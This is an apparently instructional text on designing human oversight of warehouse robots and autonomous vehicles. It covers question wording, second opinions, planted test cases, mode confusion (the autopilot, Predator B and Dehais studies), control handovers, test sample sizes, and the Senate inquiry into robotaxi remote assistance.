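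The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that the signals were off, or that the assistant couldn't see them. It would be clearer to ask which signals were on and offer the answers "flashing lights", "stop arm", "neither" and "can't tell". The car would remain stopped unless the answer was "neither".

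More options take longer to read, and people may choose "can't tell" to avoid responsibility. For a bus, that means a short wait. In the warehouse, the operator could use it for every difficult box, so the designer should track how often each person chooses it.

The picture matters as much as the wording. A still image can show flashing lights at a moment when they are off, whereas a clip of a few seconds would show them flashing. Replays also helped people identify the assembly robots' docking errors.

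The screen should also state what the robot will do after each answer. An assistant who sees "No: the car will drive past" has more reason to check the stop arm than one whose task looks like labelling a picture.

### Whether to suggest an answer

A robot can save the operator time by suggesting an answer, which the operator then only has to confirm. But some operators will confirm it without checking, and a robot that asks for help is less likely than usual to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people sometimes follow wrong advice from automated systems, and that training and instructions don't prevent this.

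Suppose the robot's suggestions are right 85% of the time, and an operator who looks properly is right 98% of the time. With suggestions, answers take 15 seconds less on average, but the operator accepts 30% of them without looking. The error rate becomes

0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.059

or about 6% instead of 2%. For socks, where an error costs ten minutes of work, the extra errors cost about 23 seconds per question, a little more than the time saved. For a vase, where an error costs 1,000 minutes, they cost 39 minutes.

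If operators accepted only 5% of suggestions without looking, the extra errors on socks would add four seconds, and the suggestions would be worthwhile. The designer therefore needs to measure how often operators accept suggestions without looking. For expensive items, the operator can answer first and see the robot's suggestion only if it differs from their answer. This keeps the operator's first judgement independent but takes more time whenever the operator and robot disagree.

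### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Suppose the first operator is wrong with probability q, and a second operator would repeat the error with probability r. If an error costs C and the second opinion costs c, asking a second person is worthwhile when

q × (1 − r) × C > c

This assumes that the robot takes the safer course if the two disagree, and it leaves out the cost of doing so needlessly.

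Suppose q = 0.02 and a second opinion takes two minutes. A second opinion is never worthwhile for a jar of sauce, because even a perfect second operator would save only two minutes. For a vase, it saves 20 × (1 − r) minutes, where r is the share of the first operator's errors that the second repeats. It saves ten minutes if r is 0.5, but only one minute if r is 0.95, which is less time than it takes.

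The evidence suggests that r can be high. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work by Wolfe and colleagues showing that when one of two searchers misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists nevertheless read every breast screening scan, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe consider it unclear how much this reduces missed cancers.

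A second person may contribute more if they see a different camera view and don't know the first answer. The designer can also ask for a second opinion only when the first answer would be dangerous if wrong. In Austin, only "No" needed checking, because a wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting until the bus moved.

### Letting the robot reject an answer

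The companies that answered Senator Markey all assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. But nobody has published what the car's sensors detected, so it is unclear whether the car had good reason to reject the answer.

The robot can combine its own estimate with the operator's answer. Let a be the robot's estimate, before it asks, that the bus's signals are on. Let m be the share of active signals that assistants miss, and k the share of inactive signals for which they correctly answer "No". After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

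a × m / (a × m + (1 − a) × k)

The table gives this chance for k = 0.98.

| Robot's estimate before asking | After "No", if assistants miss 2% | After "No", if assistants miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 23% |
| 90% | 16% | 73% |
| 99% | 67% | 97% |

A car that was 90% sure the signals were on should therefore not drive on after a single "No", even if its assistants miss only 2% of active signals. If they miss 30%, as people did with the rare targets, the signals are still probably on.

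The calculation assumes that the robot's estimate is well calibrated and that the person's errors are independent of the robot's. If glare hides the lights from the camera, the robot and the person may make the same mistake. There is also a good argument against letting the robot reject answers. It asked because it was unsure, and if its software mistakes a reflection for a flashing light, rejecting every "No" would leave it stuck behind a parked bus.

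A one-sided rule avoids much of this difficulty. The robot can reject permission to do something dangerous, but has to obey an instruction to wait. When the robot rejects an answer, it should avoid waiting indefinitely by sending the question to a second person, with the conflicting evidence marked.

### Planting test cases

A designer can make problems more frequent by adding test requests with known answers. These show which operators approve requests without looking, and may keep operators from requiring too much evidence before they report a problem.

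Wolfe and colleagues tried this in a luggage experiment that Chen and Howe describe. They inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, among 1,000 images, 2% of which did, and gave feedback only on the inserted blocks. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but raised more false alarms. Later experiments with professional baggage screeners and with cytologists, who check cell samples for cancer, found that such blocks also improved sensitivity.

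Chen and Howe compared planting extra cases with double reading, in which two people search each image. Volunteers aged 19 to 28 searched noisy images for a rotated letter T, which appeared in 4% of them. In the planted condition, one person searched each image, and extra images with a T raised the overall share to 44%. Thirteen people searched in both conditions, and others reviewed their answers.

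The odds were about 9 to 1 that the hit rate was higher with planted cases, 6 to 1 that the false-alarm rate was higher, and only about 3 to 1 that sensitivity was higher. People took 22.8 seconds to decide that a T was absent with planted cases, compared with 13.5 seconds with double reading. A second experiment, using shapes more like tumours, also found more hits, more false alarms and about the same sensitivity. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

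For a warehouse operator, more false alarms mean more good picks set aside, which may be acceptable when the items are vases. Planted cases also take up the operator's time. Raising the share of bad picks among the improved robots' requests from 8% to 20% takes about ten planted cases an hour, or five minutes of the operator's time. Matching Chen and Howe's 44% would take about 42 an hour, or 21 minutes, and would lengthen the average wait for an answer from about 35 seconds to four minutes.

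The planted cases also have to resemble the ones the operator needs to catch. In another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Pictures of crushed boxes may therefore do little to help an operator who overlooks pairs of boxes wrapped together. The effect of a burst of planted cases fades after a few dozen images, so a single burst at the start of a shift is unlikely to help for long.

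Far fewer cases are enough to measure approval habits. If one operator refuses 18 of 20 planted bad picks and another refuses two, the difference is clear, although the first operator's true refusal rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Operators should know that some requests are tests, as Chen and Howe's volunteers did. The software must also keep the answers to those tests from reaching a robot.

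## Handing over control so that both sides know who has it

An operator can correctly answer a robot's question about a vase without knowing what the robot is doing in the meantime. But when the operator takes the controls, good judgement about the scene won't help if the robot drives off when the operator expected it to wait, or if each leaves the steering to the other.

### Wrong beliefs and unclear rules

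A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and what its controls do. Mode confusion means that a person is wrong about what the machine is doing or who controls it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to three sources: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and difficulty with prediction. A warehouse operator might not notice that a robot has started driving itself. They might notice but not know that its route crosses the packing area, or not expect it to leave for the charger when its battery runs low.

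Ambiguous authority is a fault in the rules themselves, regardless of who people believe is in control. Suppose a warehouse robot must obey whoever holds the joystick and must also drive to its charger when its battery is low. If the battery runs low while someone is steering, both rules apply, and even an operator who knew every rule and saw every reading couldn't say who was in control. The software will still do something, perhaps follow whichever command arrived last, without anyone having chosen that behavior.

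A clearer display can correct a wrong belief about who has control, but if no rule settles the question, the designer has to decide which party prevails, as with conflicts for control in mixed initiative. A quick test is to give two colleagues the rules and a list of situations, and ask them separately who is in control in each. If both understand the rules but still disagree, the rules are probably unclear.

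Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais use a more formal method to find conflicts between the person and the machine. They modelled two real cases as Petri nets, diagrams that show which actions are possible in each state. Conflicts tend to appear in the nets as deadlocks, states from which no further step is possible.

### How an autopilot surprised its crew

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from airliners. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, argue that flexible automation requires the person supervising it to know more about how it works, choose the right mode, and keep track of which mode it is in. The book chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error happens only when a person has lost track of the mode and the machine interprets the same input differently in different modes. A designer can therefore reduce mode errors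 by addressing either cause.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. Setting that altitude armed the autopilot's capture function, which stops the climb at the chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate.

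Earlier in the climb, that adjustment would only have changed how fast the aircraft rose. Now it cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. The captain saw the aircraft pass 5,000 feet and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in what could have been another aircraft's airspace. The only sign that capture was no longer armed was that a display field had changed from "ALT" to blank.

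Rushby's method could find this kind of problem before anyone flies the aircraft. He describes the autopilot as a set of states and the events that change them. He then describes a pilot's likely beliefs in the same way, but more simply. In the pilot's version, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude or the pilot switches it off. A program runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match. This is a form of model checking, which engineers also use on computer chips. In 0.24 seconds, it found the problem that surprised the captain.

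The search was just as useful for checking repairs. Two other researchers had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft levelled off. When Rushby tried this, the program found that telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude now disarmed capture, which the pilot wouldn't expect. He fixed that, and the program then found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off would believe they had cancelled it, while the aircraft carried on levelling off. After one more change, the two descriptions agreed in all seven states the program could reach.

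Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment. If the pilot checked an indicator light before every action, they could still predict what each action would do.

Someone has to write down a plausible set of beliefs for the operator, because nobody can observe a real operator's beliefs directly. Rushby acknowledges that the method doesn't detect problems caused by overloaded attention or by difficulty recalling how the system works. He also didn't know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real one. So although the search is good at finding surprises, failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

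### A robot with three modes

The same search is small enough to do by hand for a simple robot. Suppose a warehouse robot has three modes, each with its own button. In Hold, it stands still and ignores the joystick. In Manual, it follows the joystick. In Route, it drives to the next bin by itself.

The only automatic change is from Manual to Route. The robot makes it when nobody has touched the joystick for ten seconds, so that a forgotten robot doesn't block the aisle. The operator's training covered only the buttons and left out this change.

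| Event | Robot's mode | Mode the operator believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| The shift starts | Hold | Hold |
| The operator presses Manual and steers up to a pallet | Manual | Manual |
| The operator studies the picture for ten seconds | Route | Manual |

The robot now drives off while the operator is still looking at the pallet.

The actual and believed modes can be paired in nine ways. To find out which pairs can occur, the designer starts with both modes at Hold and tries all four events (the three buttons and the timer) from every pair reached. The search reaches four pairs, so it takes 16 checks. The modes match in three of the pairs, and the fourth is the mismatch in the table.

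If the timer switches the robot to Hold instead, the robot no longer drives off, but an operator who pushes the joystick gets no response and may think the connection has failed. Letting any joystick movement switch the robot from Hold to Manual solves that problem but creates a worse mismatch. An operator who has pressed Hold so that a colleague can reach under the robot may bump the joystick, and the robot will move.

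It would be safer for Hold to keep ignoring the joystick. When the timer runs out, the robot could sound a tone and show "Hold: press Manual to steer". The operator may still miss the message, so the designer should run the search twice, once for an operator who checks the display before each action and once for one who doesn't. The second search will still find a mismatch, but the robot will be standing still when it happens.

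### The lever that shut off an engine

On 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B aircraft flown by US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot moved control from one console to another. Nobody on the ground was injured.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, according to FlightGlobal. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from one while a colleague operated its camera from the other, but both had a full set of aircraft controls. The accident report extract in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* describes a takeoff delayed that day because the pilot's console could not establish a link with the aircraft. AeroSafety World (2007) reports that the same console locked up during the flight and the pilot switched to the other one.

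One lever controlled the fuel valve and the propeller on the console flying the aircraft, but adjusted the camera's iris on the other console. According to the accident brief, quoted in a forum post by alph2z (2007), the lever's middle position locked the iris on the camera console but closed the fuel valve on the console flying the aircraft. The lever was usually in that position during camera work.

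The procedure required the pilot to match the controls on both consoles before switching. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and skipped this step, according to AINonline's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007). When control moved to the second console, its lever was set to fuel cutoff, and the engine stopped.

The transfer of control changed the meaning of the lever's position from a normal camera setting to a command to shut off the fuel. This happened without anyone moving the lever, and it could have happened even if everyone knew which console had control.

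The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the control station. It lists repeated, unresolved console lockups among the associated factors. The lockups matter to designers because they made a hurried transfer more likely, and it is easier to skip a checklist under time pressure.

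Software could have compared the levers and refused the transfer until they matched. But when the first console has locked up, refusing the transfer leaves the aircraft with no working controls. A better design might keep the fuel valve open after the transfer and ignore the new lever until the pilot has moved it to the matching position.

### Operators who fought a returning robot

In Nogales, a person started the transfer. Dehais, Causse and colleagues studied what happens when a robot starts one and the operator doesn't notice (*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, 2012). They had 13 people with experience of operating robots steer a real ground robot towards a target to read the words on it. While the participants were steering, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began to drive back to base by itself. The operator could regain control by moving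 the joystick, but only until they released it.

The screen showed the change by turning the battery icon orange with a "Low battery" message, flashing the mode display, and changing the mission display to "Back to base". Participants had practised this situation and been instructed to let the robot go.

Nine of the 13 kept taking control back and steering towards the target. All nine said afterwards that they had noticed none of the three changes. Eye tracking confirmed that none of the nine looked at the battery icon, while the other four all did. During the conflict, the nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the video picture.

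The instructions specified who should be in control, so this was mainly mode confusion. But the joystick let the operator override the return as often as they liked, which undermined the instructions. The joystick also made the robot's behaviour hard to interpret, because the robot seemed to roll away whenever the operator let go of it.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, briefly removed the video that operators were staring at, rather than making alarms louder or brighter. When the battery ran low, the video went blank for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds, and then the video returned with the explanation on top for three more. The robot stood still during this sequence.

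| Display | Operators | Let the robot return |
|---|---|---|
| Usual alerts only | 12 | 4 |
| Video replaced by an explanation | 11 | 10 |

If the explanation had made no difference, random assignment would have produced a gap at least this large in its favour less than 1% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of blanking the video, giving a reason and stopping the robot, so a designer who copies only one of them may get less benefit. It also tested only one kind of failure. Blanking the video would be dangerous if the robot couldn't stop first.

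The one operator who carried on in the second group understood the message but believed enough power remained. No explanation would settle that disagreement. The designer has to decide whether an operator may use the last of the battery on the target, and make the joystick work accordingly.

### Cars that leave the driver responsible

In a partly automated car, the driver is responsible for watching the road even while the car steers, so it is hard to say when a handover takes place. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that controls steering and speed. BlueCruise has a mode that requires hands on the wheel and a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways.

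In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at almost 75 miles per hour, killing its driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash. Above 65 miles per hour, the Ford's cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to keep the car from braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. A separate emergency braking system was switched on but did not activate.

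A car can't issue a takeover request for a hazard it hasn't detected, so the driver had to notice the stationary car himself. In the last five seconds he looked mainly at the central screen, where he was probably following navigation directions. His glances at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds. The driver-monitoring system still classed him as attentive and gave no alert.

Ford's system alerted drivers after five continuous seconds of inattention, but a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance forward for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. The NTSB recommended that the system also detect many short distractions that add up.

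The NTSB attributes the crash to the driver's distraction, which stemmed from relying too much on the automation. The NTSB doesn't establish that he mistook one mode for the other. He may have believed that the car would stop for a stationary vehicle, which would count as mode confusion under the wider definition, but the recorded data can't show what he believed.

A driver can also take control without a clear handover. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed. It is unclear whether he misunderstood who was in control at the time or only described it wrongly afterwards. Either way, pressing the pedal changed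 who controlled the car's speed, and a designer should make such a change as obvious as one made with a button.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

At least about six minutes before the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted the driver to hold the wheel. Each time, the car detected his hands within two seconds. Hands on the wheel show that the driver noticed the alert, but not that he knew what was ahead, even when the takeover time looks excellent.

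A forward gaze is better evidence, but it is still weak. In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. The NTSB found that the monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight.

Driving researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first useful action. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured it in a simulator without emergencies, and argued that designers should allow for the full range of drivers instead of the average one. A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent and when the request includes sound or vibration, and more slowly when they are holding a device or looking at something else.

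When a takeover is urgent, people may reach the controls sooner without understanding the situation any sooner. A designer who bases the time limit on emergency tests may also allow too little time for a calm, complete takeover.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, the car issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps operating while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe stop. The same arrangement suits a warehouse robot, which can often stop more safely than a car on a motorway.

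A remote operator can take longer to get oriented than to reach the joystick. People diagnosing the assembly robots' docking errors answered fastest after five to ten seconds of replay, so an operator who starts steering one second after a request has probably not seen enough to get oriented.

### The handover sequence

The failures above suggest a sequence of six steps for handing control to a person. The times are illustrative and apply to an operator already at the screen.

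| Step | Failure it prevents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the transfer | The operator doesn't notice that control is about to change | 1 second |
| Show the robot's state and the reason | The operator steers without understanding the problem, or fights the robot | 7 seconds |
| Match the controls | The robot jumps, stops or shuts something off | 3 seconds |
| Confirm acceptance | The robot gives control to someone who isn't ready or isn't there | 2 seconds |
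| Release control | Both parties steer, or neither does | Almost none |
| Verify the result | A dead connection or a wrong setting goes unnoticed | 2 seconds |

The announcement should name the robot and use sound as well as a message, because the operator may be looking at another robot's picture. It should also make clear that the robot is still in control, because an eager operator may otherwise start steering too early.

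The interface should show the robot's state and the reason for it where the operator is already looking. The message "Low battery: returning to base" over the video is more useful than a small orange icon beside it. For a warehouse robot, the message might be "Stopped: pallet across the aisle", shown with the robot's speed, anything in its gripper, and a replay of the last few seconds.

Matching the controls means making sure that the new controls' settings agree with what the robot is already doing. If the robot is moving at one metre per second and the joystick is centred, an immediate transfer would make it brake hard, possibly while carrying something fragile. The software can avoid this by slowing the robot smoothly before the transfer. For switches that stay where someone left them, the software can show which ones differ from the robot's current state and ignore them until they match.

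Most transfers would go well without this step. But if the controls are dangerously mismatched in one transfer out of 200, and matching them takes three seconds per transfer, preventing each mismatch takes ten minutes. The step is therefore worthwhile if a mismatch does more harm, on average, than losing ten minutes of work. Dropping a box of socks might do about that much harm, and breaking a vase far more.

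The operator should accept control by doing something that requires understanding the situation. Pressing "Accept", like touching a steering wheel, does little to show that understanding. If a pallet is blocking the aisle, the operator could click on it instead, which takes about as long and shows that they have found the problem. The robot keeps control until the operator accepts, and if nobody accepts in time, it goes to its fallback state.

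The release then changes the single record of who has control in one step, so that there are never two controllers or none. Every screen, including those of colleagues who might otherwise try to help, should show the new controller at once.

To verify the transfer, the operator commands a small movement and checks that the right robot responds correctly. The check should include anything that could fail silently, such as the gripper's vacuum. In the Predator's case, checking engine power immediately after the switch might have revealed the closed fuel valve, though possibly too late to save the aircraft.

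### How early the robot has to start

The six steps in the table take 15 seconds. A robot driving at one metre per second covers 15 metres in that time, so it can complete the handover while moving only if the aisle is clear for more than 15 metres. If it will reach the obstacle in 30 seconds and needs four seconds to stop, it can wait at most 26 seconds for the operator to accept.

Suppose most operators accept within that time, but one in ten needs 40 seconds because they are busy with another robot. In those cases the robot stops in the aisle, which is a nuisance but not a danger, and the operator can still take over afterwards. If stopping were dangerous, the robot would have to start the transfer much earlier.

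When a failure monitor gives only a second or two of warning, the robot has to stop first and stay still during the handover sequence.

Emergency stops should skip the handover sequence. Anyone who sees a hand in the bin must be able to stop the robot at once, without accepting control or proving that they understand why it is moving. The sequence applies when someone wants to restart the robot.

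The overhead also affects which interventions are worthwhile. If an operator needs only 12 seconds of steering to get around a pallet, a 15-second handover more than doubles the time. For a problem that small, the operator could instead click on a safe path for the robot to follow, without taking control.

### Giving control back

When a person hands control back, the robot can accept within milliseconds, but, as Kortenkamp and colleagues pointed out, it lacks information about what the person has changed. The operator therefore starts by pressing a button and recording anything the sensors can't detect, such as damage to a box. The robot scans the scene again, updates its plan and shows its next movement. It should accept control only if it can carry out that plan and its estimated risk has fallen below the lower of the two thresholds described earlier. Otherwise, it should refuse and show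 the reason, and the operator keeps control.

The controls have to match in this direction too. The operator either stops the robot or brings it to a speed at which it can safely continue, and the robot starts from there instead of jumping to its planned speed. After releasing control, the operator watches the robot's first movement before turning to another robot. Recording the changes might take five seconds, looking at the scene again two, and watching the first movement three.

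Letting go of the joystick shouldn't count as handing control back. The operator may be studying the picture, answering a colleague or reaching for the mouse, and may expect the robot to stay where it is. If the joystick is untouched for too long, the robot should go to Hold and announce the change. It should drive on only after someone has completed the handback.

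## Testing the scheme before and during use

The threshold, the queue and the handover sequence affect each other. A lower threshold lengthens the queue, and an operator who has fallen behind may accept control without looking properly, so the designer has to test the whole scheme as well as its parts.

### What to measure together

A designer can improve almost any single measure by making another worse. For example, a robot that asks about every pick has no unflagged failures, meaning failures that happen without a request, but it overloads the operator with questions.

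| Measure | How it can improve while the work gets worse | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged failures | Robots ask about everything | Needless requests |
| Needless requests | Robots ask only when failure is obvious | Unflagged failures |
| Time to answer | Operators approve without looking | Correctness of answers |
| Correctness of answers | Operators take minutes over each one, or choose "can't tell" | Time to answer |
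| Idle robot time | Robots guess instead of waiting | Unflagged failures |
| Operator workload | Operators stop checking | Correctness on planted cases |
| Orders shipped correctly and on time | The week's orders were easy | Results on a fixed set of cases |

The last measure is the closest to what customers care about, but it doesn't show which part of the scheme went wrong.

### Why fewer interventions can be bad news

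Suppose the warehouse robots send 80 requests an hour, and a month later they send 65. Two quite different changes could produce that drop.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Unflagged failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At first: 2% of picks would fail, and the detector catches 90% of those | 80 | 2.4 |
| The robots improved: only 0.5% of picks would fail | 65 | 0.6 |
| The robots ask less readily: 2% would still fail, and the detector catches 60% | 65 | 9.6 |

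A manager who sees only the requests can't tell the second row from the third, although the third has 16 times as many unflagged failures. Requests per hour also fall when robots stand idle, so requests per pick is a better measure.

The designer can separate these explanations by running the old and new software on the same recorded cases. If the new version hands fewer decisions to a human and misses no more failures than the old one, it has probably improved.

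### Replaying recorded cases

Replaying old cases is the least demanding test because it uses no robot time. The designer takes picks with known outcomes, calculates the trigger for each, and counts how many requests each of several thresholds would have produced. Suppose 200 of 10,000 such picks failed. Scaled to the warehouse's 1,200 picks an hour, the results might look like this.

| Threshold | Requests per hour | Unflagged failures per hour | Mean wait for the operator |
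|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14 | 15 | 4 seconds |
| 20% | 34 | 10 | 12 seconds |
| 10% | 70 | 5 | 41 seconds |
| 5% | 118 | 1 | 24 minutes |

The 5% threshold would catch nearly every failure, but the operator couldn't keep up. For ordinary stock, 10% looks like a better starting point, with separate thresholds for expensive items.

The replay also tests calibration. If 300 picks had an estimated risk between 10% and 20%, roughly 30 to 60 should have failed.

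The threshold that performs best in replay will do so partly by luck, so the designer should choose it using data from some shifts and check it against data from others. Replay also can't show how operators would answer, or what would have happened if new software had chosen a different grip.

### Comparing the scheme with simpler ones

A scheme for handing over decisions should do better than leaving them all to the robot or all to a person, but in Banik and Hovakimyan's drone simulation, the single error threshold did worse than either. An operator who needs two minutes per pick can do only 30 an hour, so the comparison with full human control has to use a sample of picks.

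Another useful comparison is with asking at random, since a trigger that barely beats random asking isn't worth the computing time. If the robots asked about 70 randomly chosen picks an hour, they would flag about 1.4 of the 24 picks that would fail. The 10% threshold flags about 19.

### Full shifts with real operators

A 20-minute trial can't show how someone answers at the end of a working day. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, assigns its remote staff to 12-hour shifts. A trial for such a job should last as long as the shift and include night work, with results for the first and last hours reported separately.

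Detecting a decline takes more data than one shift provides. Suppose operators miss 10% of planted bad picks in the first two hours of a shift and 20% in the last two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the designer needs about 200 planted cases in each period. At ten cases an hour, collecting them takes ten shifts, preferably spread over several operators.

### Causing trouble on purpose

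Ordinary shifts may not include the events that matter most, so the designer has to create them, in simulation or with sturdy items.

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Makes all 20 robots ask within a minute | The operator gets urgent questions first, and the other robots stay in safe fallback states |
| Cuts the connection at each step of a handover | One party has control at every moment, and the robot reaches its fallback state |
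| Gives a dangerous wrong answer | The robot rejects it and sends the question to a second person |
| Answers after the time limit | The software treats the answer as late |

If the operator takes 30 seconds per answer, the last of the 20 robots waits nine and a half minutes, even if no other questions arrive. If the usual 70 questions an hour keep coming, the operator needs about 24 minutes to clear the backlog. Waymo called the San Francisco blackout a "novel challenge", according to a filing by its competitor Tesla (2026), but a rehearsal with many traffic lights out at once might have exposed the backlog.

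A test should include both unsafe path suggestions and factual errors. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that it checks every software release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions. The assistant in Austin instead gave a wrong fact about a school bus.

### How many runs are enough

If each run has a probability p of an unflagged failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the designer needs so many clean runs that a robot with a 1% rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

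0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 runs. Roughly, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. If any run fails, the test has to be longer.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A 1% rate of unflagged failures may still be far too high. At 1,200 picks an hour, that is 12 an hour, which might be tolerable for socks but not for vases.

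A good robot can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 299 runs without an unflagged failure. In the replay example, the 10% threshold left unflagged failures in 0.38% of picks, and a robot with that rate has only a 32% chance of passing. Allowing two failures in 628 runs raises its chance to 57%, with the same protection against passing a bad robot. The designer has to fix the number of runs and allowed failures in advance, because almost any robot would eventually pass if the test were restarted after every failure.

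Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because 300 picks from the same few bins share lighting, wrapping and stock. If the picks come in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, a standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 300 picks then count as about 62 independent picks, which is enough to rule out only rates above roughly 5%. Spreading the test over many deliveries and days helps more than adding picks from the same bin.

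Someone also has to check the outcome of every run, including those without complaints.

### Monitoring in service

Once the robots are at work, random audits of unflagged picks continue the test and also correct the bias in intervention records. At the 10% threshold, 960 audits should include about four failures. That many audits would take ten shifts at the earlier rate.

The designer can set a limit in advance, such as investigating if audits find nine or more failures in ten shifts. If the failure rate has not changed, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of ten-shift periods. If the rate triples, the audits will reach the limit within the first ten shifts about 82% of the time. A serious failure should prompt an investigation at once, whatever the count.

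Some changes call for a new threshold before any audit finds a problem.

| Change | Why the old threshold may be wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New control policy or model settings | The same score may mean a different risk | Replay and calibration |
| New site or type of stock | The recorded cases no longer resemble the work | New labelled cases, with more frequent questions at first |
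| More robots | The same threshold produces more requests | Load calculation and burst test |
| New operators or screens | Answers may be slower or less accurate | Shift trials with planted cases |
| More expensive goods | An error costs more | Cost calculation |

A change in fleet size is easy to overlook because each robot behaves as before. With one operator and the 10% threshold, the average wait is 41 seconds for 20 robots but would be about 35 minutes for 34.

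In its reply to Senator Markey, the robotaxi company Zoox said it handles this problem by monitoring how busy its remote staff are. It can bring in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Reducing the number of cars works even when no extra staff can be found in time.

### The Senate inquiry

Outsiders know far less about these schemes than the companies do. On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven operators how often their vehicles request remote help, per mile or per trip, and how often that help changes the vehicle's plan. He also asked about staffing, delays, licences, training, security and any crash in which remote help played a part. His office published its findings and the companies' replies on 31 March.

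The table combines delays reported by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey with details from the companies' replies.

| Company | One-way network delay | Staffing and shifts | How the company checks remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Two US sites; 12-hour shifts | Performance metrics and recorded sessions |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst | One US site; shifts of 7¾ hours | Interaction records and live observation |
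| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | One US site | Completed requests; time to connect and resolve |
| Nuro | 200 ms | US centres | Performance monitoring and session logs |
| Tesla | Not given | Two US sites; 7½ hours of active work | Random audits of help requests |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | About 70 on duty; two US and two Philippine sites | Correctness and handling time |
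| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Several US centres | Tests, audits and live supervision |

Only Waymo disclosed how many people are on duty. It called its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, although its figures for staff and fleet size are enough to calculate it.

Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person starts to deal with it, but most of the reported delays cover only the time a signal takes to travel. A signal delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters if the car then waits ten minutes for someone to become free. Waymo put its average total time at "a matter of seconds" but gave no worst case, the figure that would have mattered in the blackout.

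None of the seven companies stated how often its vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that the figures aren't standardised and could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number isn't material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. They have a point, since a count alone can't distinguish a better car from one that asks for help too rarely. Publishing the count together with figures for wrong answers, waiting times and stoppages would address this better than withholding it.

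The trends that companies did disclose have the same weakness. Waymo reports that its requests per mile have fallen materially. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. That share could fall if other kinds of requests increased, even if the number of requests about stationary obstacles stayed the same.

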